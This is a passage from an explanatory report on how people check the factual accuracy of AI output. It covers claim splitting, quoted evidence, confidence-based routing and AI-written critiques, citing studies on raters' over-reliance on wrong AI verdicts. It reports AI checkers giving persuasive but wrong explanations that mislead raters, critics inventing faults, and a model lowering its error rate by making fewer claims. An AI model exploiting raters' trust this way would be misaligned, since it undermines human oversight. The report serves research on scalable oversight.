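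If the 100 cases are representative, the raters' labels were wrong for about 23% of all the claims and SAFE's for about 7%, not counting claims on which both made the same mistake. But these figures combine two kinds of error, accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. The examples from FActScore are all of raters rejecting true claims, so the comparison does not show what share of the false claims the raters caught.

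VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports an objection from the AI researcher Gary Marcus that "superhuman" here might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. That description is a little unfair given the freelancers' wages and fact-checking background, and the restriction to Wikipedia is a better reason for caution. SAFE also makes mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive search snippets led it to wrongly accept the claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

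OpenAI ran a similar check on the model judge it used to measure factual errors in GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the judge extracted claims from answers to typical ChatGPT prompts and looked them up online, and people independently assessed the same claims. The people agreed with the judge 75% of the time. A manual inspection of the disagreements showed that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave OpenAI confidence in using the judge.

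The card omits how many claims the people assessed, who inspected the disagreements and how often each side was right. It also omits the share of errors in the sample, which makes the 75% agreement hard to interpret. The judge found errors in 12.9% of the claims that GPT-4o, an older model, made on such prompts. If the judge and the people had each flagged 12.9% of claims at random, they would have agreed on 77.5%. The people also assessed only claims that the judge had extracted, so the check could not reveal errors in claims the judge had missed.

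In Wilde and colleagues' check, specialists with fact-checking experience labelled claims about the news with the question, the full answer and its date in front of them. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.39. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to read a claim, for example whether the evidence justified "most states" in a sentence about the UN Security Council. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the model judge had flagged and the specialists had accepted. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim had an identifiable problem, such as stating that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

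All three checks found that people often make mistakes on single claims, even though they know exactly what to look up after the answer is split. Freelancers also made mistakes in *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of unsupported statements in generated text, although they had only nine or ten articles to search for each claim. The researchers had to overrule some labels because the freelancers had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions.

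### Where splitting fails

A claim can become unclear when it is separated from the rest of the answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original answer, but 13 were unclear without the surrounding text. The freelancers in VeriTrail could label a claim "I Don't Understand the Claim". The researchers excluded those labels from the analysis, which left fewer human verdicts on those claims.

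Adding context back to a claim can also introduce information that was not in the text. *TriQua* (2026) compares several splitting methods and finds that VeriScore most often produced self-contained claims but sometimes added such information. For example, a model could draw on its training data to replace "the hospital" in "he discovered it at the hospital" with "St Mary's", where Fleming worked, correcting the answer's error before any rater sees it.

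Splitting an answer into claims can hide an error when true statements combine into a false one. An example is "Penicillin went into mass production because Fleming, Florey and Chain had won the Nobel Prize." Both events happened, but mass production came first. Splitting the sentence at "because" leaves two true claims and drops the false causal link. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists merging distinct facts into a misleading claim among the errors that models make in long research reports, and it labels whole sentences to avoid noise from faulty extraction.

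When people rate larger units of text, they tend to forgive a small error if the rest is mostly correct. This affects overall grades of long medical answers. Zhang and colleagues saw the same tendency in work on whole summaries and found signs of it within single sentences. They split about 10,000 sentences from two datasets into claims, roughly five per sentence, and had five language models check them. All five models rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that human raters had accepted in one dataset, and in 9.8% in the other. A manual audit confirmed that some of these sentences contained unsupported claims.

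Claim-by-claim checking cannot detect what an answer leaves out, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her removal from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. A model can also raise its factual precision by making fewer claims. On typical ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI found that 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per answer (5.9 compared with 6.8).

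Finally, the splitter may make mistakes. In *MedRAGChecker* (2026), researchers inspected 50 sets of claims that a small model had extracted from medical answers. The model had broken one fact into redundant claims in 12 sets, left several facts joined in 8, and invented a claim in 3. One answer mentioned ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, and the model added that doctors prefer them to another class for diabetic patients. If a rater flags that claim, the splitter's error is counted against the answer.

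Redundant claims can distort factual precision because every claim has the same weight, although MedRAGChecker treats them as harmless for its own scores. Adding "Penicillin is a medicine" and "The Nobel Prize is an award" to the Fleming list would raise its score from 89% to 91%. Trivial claims also waste a rater's time. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), experts graded the output of four splitting methods without knowing which method had produced it. The paper gives "2025 is a date" as an example of a worthless claim.

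### Does splitting help people find more errors?

Most tests of splitting measure its effect on automatic fact-checkers, and the results are mixed. In *CREDENCE*, splitting raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific claims but by only 0.2 points on claims that were already simple. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but can do harm when the evidence is coarse or the labels are noisy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also notes that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker.

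No published experiment seems to isolate how splitting an answer into claims affects the share of errors that human raters catch. LongEval came close. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses by changing names or adding negations, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. Highlighting source passages that might support each clause didn't help, as raters then judged 92% correctly. But no group searched for the same errors in whole summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how many raters would have found without the splitting. Half of the clauses also contained an error, far more than in ordinary work.

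Even after splitting, accuracy depends on who does the rating. In a screening task for the same study, crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 62% of clauses correctly, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience and about 50% expected from guessing.

Splitting may help because it makes raters judge every claim. A rater with the Fleming list has to judge the claim about Guy's Hospital, even if the rest of the biography reads well. But splitting also makes errors rarer among the items a rater sees. A biography with one error among 34 claims becomes 33 true items and one false one, and people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. A rater who has just confirmed that Fleming was Scottish, a scientist and the discoverer of penicillin may approve the hospital claim out of habit.

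An experiment could test whether splitting answers into claims helps raters find errors. Two groups would check the same answers with the same planted errors, one reading whole texts and the other reading lists of claims. Both groups would need the same total time per answer, since raters usually spend longer on a list and could find more errors just because of the extra time. A third group, given the full answer next to the list, would show whether raters miss some errors because the list lacks context. The planted errors should include false connections between true facts, which a list of claims may hide.

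## Search results and quoted evidence

A rater who receives "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin at Guy's Hospital" as a separate claim still has to look it up, which is the slow step that hurried raters skip. Software can save time by doing some or all of this work, but it can also lead the rater to a wrong verdict, so researchers have tested how much of the work software should do.

### From a search box to a verdict

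The table shows the main forms of help, using the hospital claim as an example.

| Help | What the rater sees | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search box | An empty field | Choose search terms, find and read pages, compare, decide |
| Search results | A list of pages with short extracts | Choose and read pages, compare, decide |
| Quoted evidence | A sentence from one page that places the discovery at St Mary's | Compare the quotation with the claim, decide |
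| Reasoning | A paragraph arguing that the quotation contradicts the claim | Check the argument, decide |
| Verdict | The label "Inaccurate" | Accept or overrule the label |
| Confidence score | "Inaccurate, 85%" | Decide how far to trust the label |

Systems often combine search results, quotations and verdicts. The search may miss the right page, the quotation may be genuine but irrelevant, and the verdict may be wrong even when the quotation is right. A rater checking a claim about penicillin can notice that a quotation never mentions the drug, but a wrong verdict shown alone gives the rater nothing to examine.

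### Quotations beside the answer

Two early systems placed quotations next to the answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to search the web, copy extracts from pages and write an answer that cited them. Raters were given two answers to the same question. They read each answer with its extracts, rated the trustworthiness of the sources, and marked how well the extracts supported each claim. They then compared the answers on several criteria and gave an overall rating. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, but for most of the project raters could skip everything except the overall rating in 90% of comparisons.

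Nakano and colleagues thought that independent fact-checking would be too difficult and subjective, so they did not require raters to do their own research and asked only whether a reliable extract or common knowledge supported each claim. This is easier to judge than whether the claim is true, but it is not equivalent. The researchers warned that their procedure rewards a model for picking extracts that raters find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

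*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used a simpler format. Its model, GopherCite, gave an answer with a single quotation, and the software ensured that the quotation matched its source word for word. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it.

A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters marked 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as both plausible and supported. In a separate check, raters compared the same answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones and judged only 22.4% to be truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore marked as plausible and supported but not judged truthful. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted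 the company's slogan. Raters marked this answer as supported, even though the instructions told them to reject answers they knew to be false and their comments suggest that they saw the problem with such answers.

Neither study measured whether raters found more errors with the quotations than without them.

### Wikipedia passages or an explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared people who had help with people who had none. The researchers divided 80 crowd workers into five groups of 16, and each worker judged 20 claims without a time limit. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half of the claims were false.

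Workers who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Another group also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs selected by a search program, about 1,900 words in total, and was right 73% of the time. Workers who instead saw an explanation ChatGPT wrote from the same paragraphs were right 74% of the time. They took 1.0 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for workers who saw the paragraphs.

Although these averages favor the explanation, workers' accuracy depended heavily on whether ChatGPT had reached the right verdict, which it did on only 78% of the claims.

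| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two explanations, one for each side | 73% | 56% |

Workers who read a wrong explanation did worse than those who read nothing. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When workers did overrule a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled this false, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts,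 and was buried in the Bronx.

Workers who saw both the passages and the explanation still did worse when the explanation was wrong than workers who saw only the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read both. Showing one explanation for the claim and one against it removed the harm from wrong explanations, but also more than half of the benefit from right ones.

### Measuring over-reliance

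Over-reliance means that a rater follows an assistant when it is wrong and does worse than they would have without it. Measuring it requires a group of unaided raters, because the items that an assistant gets wrong are often harder for people too. In the study by Si and colleagues, even workers who saw only the claim were 12 percentage points less accurate on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong than on those it got right. Without this group, the whole gap between 87% and 35% would seem to come from the assistant.

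Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, express accuracy on the two sets of items as conditional probabilities:

q₁ = Pr(human correct | AI correct)

q₀ = Pr(human correct | AI wrong)

If the AI is correct on a share *a* of the items, overall human accuracy is:

accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

Over-reliance appears as a drop in q₀ when raters get help. ChatGPT's explanations lowered q₀ from 49% to 35%. Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which the rater gives a wrong verdict even though the assistant is right. Its rate is 1 − q₁, which was 13% for the workers with explanations.

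The formula shows that an assistant can raise overall accuracy while making people worse at correcting its mistakes. If the assistant is right often enough, the gain in q₁ outweighs the loss in q₀. A study that reports only overall accuracy would not reveal this loss.

### A five-step checker at Google DeepMind

The most detailed test of what to show raters is in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label.

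The researchers also built an AI checker that could act as a model judge or as an assistant to raters. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searches the web, as many times as necessary, for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which must match the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the quotations show about each claim and rates the claim.
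5. It rates the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim in it is.

The checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the majority verdict of the remaining runs, about 33 per sentence on average. The checker's confidence was the share of these runs that agreed with the majority. If 20 out of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

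The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, and selected them for general competence but not for skill in fact-checking. The raters could search the web even without the checker, which makes the study a harder test of assistance than a comparison with people who see only a claim.

In the first wave, 475 people judged the sentences unaided. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes of about five or six raters per sentence were right 80.6% of the time. The checker was right 87.7% of the time.

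### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority votes were right 71.3%. This suggests confidence-based routing, in which the checker labels the sentences where its confidence is high and people label the rest.

The 280 uncertain sentences made up 14.6% of the total. On the other 85.4%, the checker was right about 92.4% of the time, so the combined accuracy was:

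0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% = 89.3%

This is 1.6 points better than the checker alone. The possible gain is limited because a checker can be confident and wrong. Only about 111 of its roughly 236 mistakes were among the sentences that went to people. Even perfect raters would have left the other 125 in place, for a combined accuracy of about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, as they acknowledge, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences.

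### Why quotations helped more than verdicts

The researchers then tested whether the checker could help people with sentences for which its confidence was low. They divided new sessions into ten conditions, with an average of 72 raters in each, and no rater took part in more than one. One group had no help, one saw only search results, and one saw search results with quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw a short debate made up of two outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

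Only search results with quotations significantly improved individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% without help to 73.3%. (A chart caption in the paper lists unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix lists 67.3%, which also fits the breakdown below.) Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, neither significantly different from accuracy without help.

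Splitting the results by whether the checker was right shows why adding reasoning and verdicts did not help. The 45% in the last row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other figures.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

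Showing raters quotations raised their accuracy by 8 points when the checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the checker was right but lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Because the checker was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, the losses offset most of the gain. Raters relied too much on the verdicts despite a tutorial and on-screen warnings telling them that the checker could be wrong.

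One likely explanation is that raters can accept a verdict without thinking further, but they still have to compare a quotation with the sentence. The checker may also have found the right page but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case its verdict would mislead a rater even though the quotation would help.

The best form of help also depends on which sentences people see. If the accuracies in the table held for other sentences, adding reasoning and verdicts would beat quotations alone once the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. Showing verdicts might therefore look better in an experiment on all 1,918 sentences, even though it works poorly on the uncertain ones. Some fuller forms of help did better than quotations on sentences where the checker was more confident, but on those sentences the checker alone was more accurate than any group of raters, so there was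 little reason to ask people.

The evidence for quotations is promising but not very strong. The improvement over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but the study compared nine forms of help, and at least one could easily reach that level by chance. A Bonferroni correction, a strict but standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, would require a p-value below about 0.006. The finding that quotations did no harm rests on only about 111 sentences. The study also measured accuracy, not error recall, so the gain could come from raters catching more false sentences, wrongly flagging fewer true ones, or both.

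Every form of help slowed raters down. They took longest with search results alone, which hardly improved their accuracy. They may have read all of the results because no one had picked out the useful parts.

### Bonuses did not prevent over-reliance

Jain and colleagues also compared raters who did the same task with and without a bonus, which the earlier fact-checking studies with bonuses had not done. Raters offered the bonus could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unaided raters judged 68.9% of the 280 sentences correctly with the bonus and 67.3% without it, which was not a significant difference. On the sentences that the checker got wrong, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from about 61% to 67%, which was barely significant.

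Raters offered bonuses still followed the checker's wrong verdicts. Bonuses also narrowed the advantage of quotations. With a bonus, raters who saw quotations were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for unaided raters, and the difference was no longer significant. The researchers ran the assisted bonus groups a week after the unaided one, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### The 91.3% result and practised raters

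The ten conditions had too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes, so the researchers reran the version with search results and quotations, using 264 people. In this rerun, majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Combining those votes with the checker's verdicts on the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study.

Some of the gain over the earlier 89.3% could come from practice rather than from the quotations. The unaided votes came from the first wave, while the new run was open to people who had taken part in previous experiments.

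A later wave with the same pool of raters provides a better comparison because both the assisted and unaided groups had more practice by then. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the ten-condition experiment. This increase of nearly 7 points is slightly larger than the gain from quotations in that experiment.

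With these raters, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Individual raters who saw the checker's full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, judged 70.0% of the uncertain sentences correctly, significantly less than the 74.1% that unaided raters got right. The table shows the effect on routing, using majority votes for the sentences that went to people.

| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
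|---|---|
| The checker | 87.7% |
| First-wave raters, no help | 89.3% |
| Raters with quotations, earlier participants readmitted | 91.3% |
| Practised raters, no help | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with full output, including verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The practised groups had only about 3.6 ratings per sentence, fewer than in the 91.3% run, so their majority votes may have been less accurate. They can still be compared with each other, and among them the quotations added only 0.2 points.

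Experienced raters may have learned to find the same pages as the checker, so the quotations added little to what they already knew. They may also have improved partly by working more slowly. Raters judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and 13 in the last, although three of the four groups in the last wave also had the checker's output to read. Either way, a company that tests an assistant on new raters needs to test it again once those raters are experienced.

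### What the checker's final verdict leaves out

Jain and colleagues counted the checker as right or wrong by its final verdict. This makes sense for measuring the effect of showing that verdict, but it works less well for raters who saw only search results and quotations. Suppose the checker quotes a page that places Fleming's discovery at St Mary's, misreads it, and labels the Guy's Hospital claim accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation can easily reach the right answer, but the study would still count the checker as wrong.

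The 64.0% accuracy on such sentences does not show that raters can resist misleading quotations, because many of the quotations may not have been misleading. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. A better test would have someone judge the quotations separately, without seeing the verdict, and record whether they point to the right answer, the wrong one or neither.

Poor evidence seems to reduce accuracy. In the study by Si and colleagues, the ten Wikipedia passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. Workers who had the passages did considerably worse on those claims than on the others.

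The reference labels are also uncertain. The researchers reviewed some of them and found them very accurate, but even raters with fact-checking experience make mistakes, as the comparison between SAFE and the FActScore raters showed. If the trained raters overlooked an error that the checker found, a rater who accepted the checker's correct evidence would appear to be over-relying on it.

### Do the results hold for other tasks and assistants?

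Jain and colleagues tested one assistant on one task. Two later studies, both co-authored by Jain, tested routing and assistance more widely, with less success.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and routing uncertain ones to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

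Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on a small set of questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but people did no worse than they did without help, so the result does not meet this report's definition. People did show signs of anchoring, tending to settle on the first suggestion and dismiss the second even when it was correct.

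Shi and colleagues found a clearer case of over-reliance in a study of 3,957 items and 416 raters. They showed raters up to three possible answers with short explanations, in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage them from simply accepting the model's first choice. The accuracy of majority votes barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. Accuracy rose on the items that the model got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items it got wrong.

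On one set of factual questions, the suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant had no web search for these questions, which may explain some of the drop. The comparisons are also observational, and "wrong" refers to an answer the model gave separately, which may not have been among the suggestions a rater saw.

Routing did no better in this study, although people and the model often made different mistakes. Choosing the right source for every item would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the model alone to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help, even the best routing rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the more accurate source alone.

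The two follow-ups show that suggested answers can mislead people on other tasks. Neither gave raters search results and quotations without suggested answers, so they do not test whether quoted evidence avoids the problem on those tasks.

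## AI-written critiques

A rater with search results and quotations still has to spot the detail that conflicts with them. A critique points to the detail directly. A critique model reads a question and an answer and lists the faults it finds, and the rater accepts, edits or rejects each one. For the penicillin answer that names the wrong hospital, the list might include these:

| Critique | What it is | What the rater should do |
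|---|---|---|
| Fleming worked at St Mary's, so he did not discover penicillin at Guy's. | A real error | Accept it |
| The answer should name the species of mould. | A nitpick, since the answer states nothing false here | Reject it in a factuality task |
| Ernst Chain did not share the 1945 prize. | An invented fault | Reject it |

A wrong verdict can lead a rater to accept a false claim or flag a true one. A list of faults mainly leads raters to flag claims, so its typical harm is a false alarm. It can also cause a miss if it leaves out an error and the rater assumes the list is complete.

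### An early critic for summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) describes a model that OpenAI trained to critique summaries covering one aspect of a text. One such summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game, and the model's critique identified the error.

The model learned by imitation. Raters wrote summaries, wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and marked whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers trained one model on all of these tasks and repeated the cycle with its new outputs. Because the model had also learned to judge critiques, it could rank its own:

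helpfulness score = Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No))

Pr(Yes) is the probability that the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether a critique is valid and helpful.

In the experiment, raters listed as many faults in a summary as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight AI-written critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, and could copy any of them into their own list. The raters who saw critiques reported about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They found faults in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone, and gave an average quality rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

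Longer lists could mean that raters accepted bad critiques. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. The same people later checked whether raters had found the flaw and whether the raters' other critiques were valid. The last row of the table can be derived from the two above it.

| Misleading summaries | No help | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
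| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Raters found many more of the flaws with almost no loss of precision, though they still missed more than half. Every misleading summary contained a flaw, so this check does not show how often critiques lead raters to fault a flawless summary. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor faults or missing content, and critiques about accuracy increased only modestly, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about factual errors.

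Assisted raters used about as many AI critiques as unassisted raters found in total, and wrote only about half as many of their own as unassisted raters did. They may have skipped faults that the AI critiques already covered, or searched less.

### CriticGPT and code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, continued this work at OpenAI with a critic called CriticGPT, built on GPT-4. The study is often cited as evidence that critiques help raters, but its main evidence is about short pieces of code, mostly in Python. The researchers trained the critic in four steps:

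1. Raters inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
4. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers trained the critic to write critiques that this model scored highly.

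Planting the bugs made the rankings more reliable. When raters compared critiques of unaltered code, they agreed less about which critique was better, and a critic trained only on those comparisons performed much worse.

The human reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. When ChatGPT had introduced the bugs itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

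In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The comparison on ChatGPT's own bugs came out as follows:

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Reviewers often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. They therefore improved the precision of the reviews, while the critic found most of the errors that the reviews caught.

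The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because answers in which the critic reported a problem were probably worse than average to begin with. The paper also doesn't break the problems down by type, so it is unclear how many were factual.

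### Longer lists and invented faults

McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, but also to include a nitpick or an invented bug. They built a way of adjusting this balance. The software makes the critic quote a passage and comment on it, repeats this to build 28 candidate critiques, and selects the one with the highest total:

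predicted rating + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A higher length modifier produces longer critiques that report more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best labels.

The best setting depends on how well raters recognise invented faults. Suppose a critic names a share *c* of the errors, raters accept a share *a* of its correct critiques, and they find a share *h* of the other errors on their own. Then:

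assisted error recall = c·a + (1 − c)·h

The table applies this to 100 answers with one error each, using hypothetical numbers. In this example, raters accept 80% of the real faults listed in the critiques and 20% of the invented ones, find 20% of the errors the critiques miss, and raise no other false alarms.

| Critic | Errors named | Faults invented | Error recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
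| Short lists | 50 | 30 | 50% | 6 | 89% |
| Long lists | 70 | 150 | 62% | 30 | 67% |

If raters accepted only 5% of the invented faults, they would have the same 89% precision with long lists as with short ones and would still find 12 more errors. If raters relied on the critic instead of searching for errors themselves, recall would fall to 40% with short lists and 56% with long ones.

### Critiques of factual text

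Later researchers have used the accept-or-reject procedure to repair reference labels for factual text. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues started with summaries that earlier raters had marked as consistent or inconsistent with a source document. They turned the raters' explanations into a list of 1,627 separate errors. They then prompted a language model to suggest as many more errors as it could, and accepted or rejected each suggestion themselves.

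This raised the total to 2,131 errors, an increase of 31%. Of 500 summaries that the earlier raters had marked as consistent, 128 contained an error. Another 284 kept their label, and the researchers dropped the remaining 88 because they could not decide whether the suggested errors were real. A model judge scored against the original labels would have lost points for flagging any of the 128 summaries with errors.

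The model may not account for all of the gain, because the researchers were more careful than the original raters and no group searched the same summaries again without the model's suggestions. But the accept-or-reject decisions were fairly consistent, with two people agreeing on 88% of the 150 examples they both labelled (Cohen's kappa 0.73).

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tested four language models from 2024 as critics, and higher recall again came with lower precision. With a plain instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 26% of the errors, and 78% of the errors it reported were real. When told to reason step by step, it found 67% of the errors, and 66% of those it reported were real.

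Few of the false alarms were pure inventions. Most often, the critics failed to see that a fact followed from the source, or complained that the summary left something out, although the prompt asked only about facts in the summary. The errors they missed most often were statements that were true but absent from the source. When the researchers replaced such statements with false ones, the critic caught 88.1% of the replacements. A critic may therefore be better at finding false statements than at checking whether a document supports a true one.

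*JuICE* (2026), which tests how well model judges find cultural errors, is stricter about accepting errors found by models. Two language models and native speakers from four countries separately marked errors in AI answers. An error found by a model entered the reference labels only if both human raters for that answer agreed it was an error. This rule removes many invented errors but also some real ones. If each rater independently recognised 80% of the real errors found by the models, both would accept only 64% of them.

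Some developers instead check the critiques before anyone relies on them. *PremiseCheck* (2026) is a tool that checks human and AI reviewers' comments on scientific papers. In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper lacked a comparison with an existing method, although the paper included one. A rater would have to search the paper to reject this critique, which could take as long as looking for errors without help.

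A second critique can also check the first. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with exam questions. On a set of mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams, a small language model answered 46% correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who judged AI-written critiques of those answers were right 56%. The second gain is small, and solving a maths problem is different from checking a fact.

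### Noticing a fault and revising a rating

All of these procedures depend on raters recognising when the AI is wrong. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured this directly in a different domain, the evaluation of teaching videos. Its AI system scores each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and explains each score. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, marked how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings.

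The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points without telling the experts, and kept 26 of these planted errors after discarding unclear cases. The experts caught 44% of them, which meant rating their agreement with the score as 1 or 2 out of 5. They also gave 10% of correct AI scores a 1 or 2. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 55% of four-point errors and 29% of two-point errors. They caught 51% of the altered scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

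In this test, about 59% of the experts' objections were justified, but that share was high because planted errors made up a quarter of the scores analysed. If only one AI score in 20 were wrong and the experts objected at the same rates, the share would fall to about 19%.

Even when the experts disagreed with the AI, they seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Only 17% of the revisions in the planted-error cases moved towards the planted score. Low revision does not mean that the experts failed in those cases, because an expert whose rating was already right has no need to change it. It is more of a problem when the AI is right and the expert is wrong, because the expert's mistake stays in the labels.

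One of EduPanel's correct findings shows how this could happen. A biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation when rating alone. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A critique can alert such a rater to the error, but the rater may still not be able to tell whether the critique is right.

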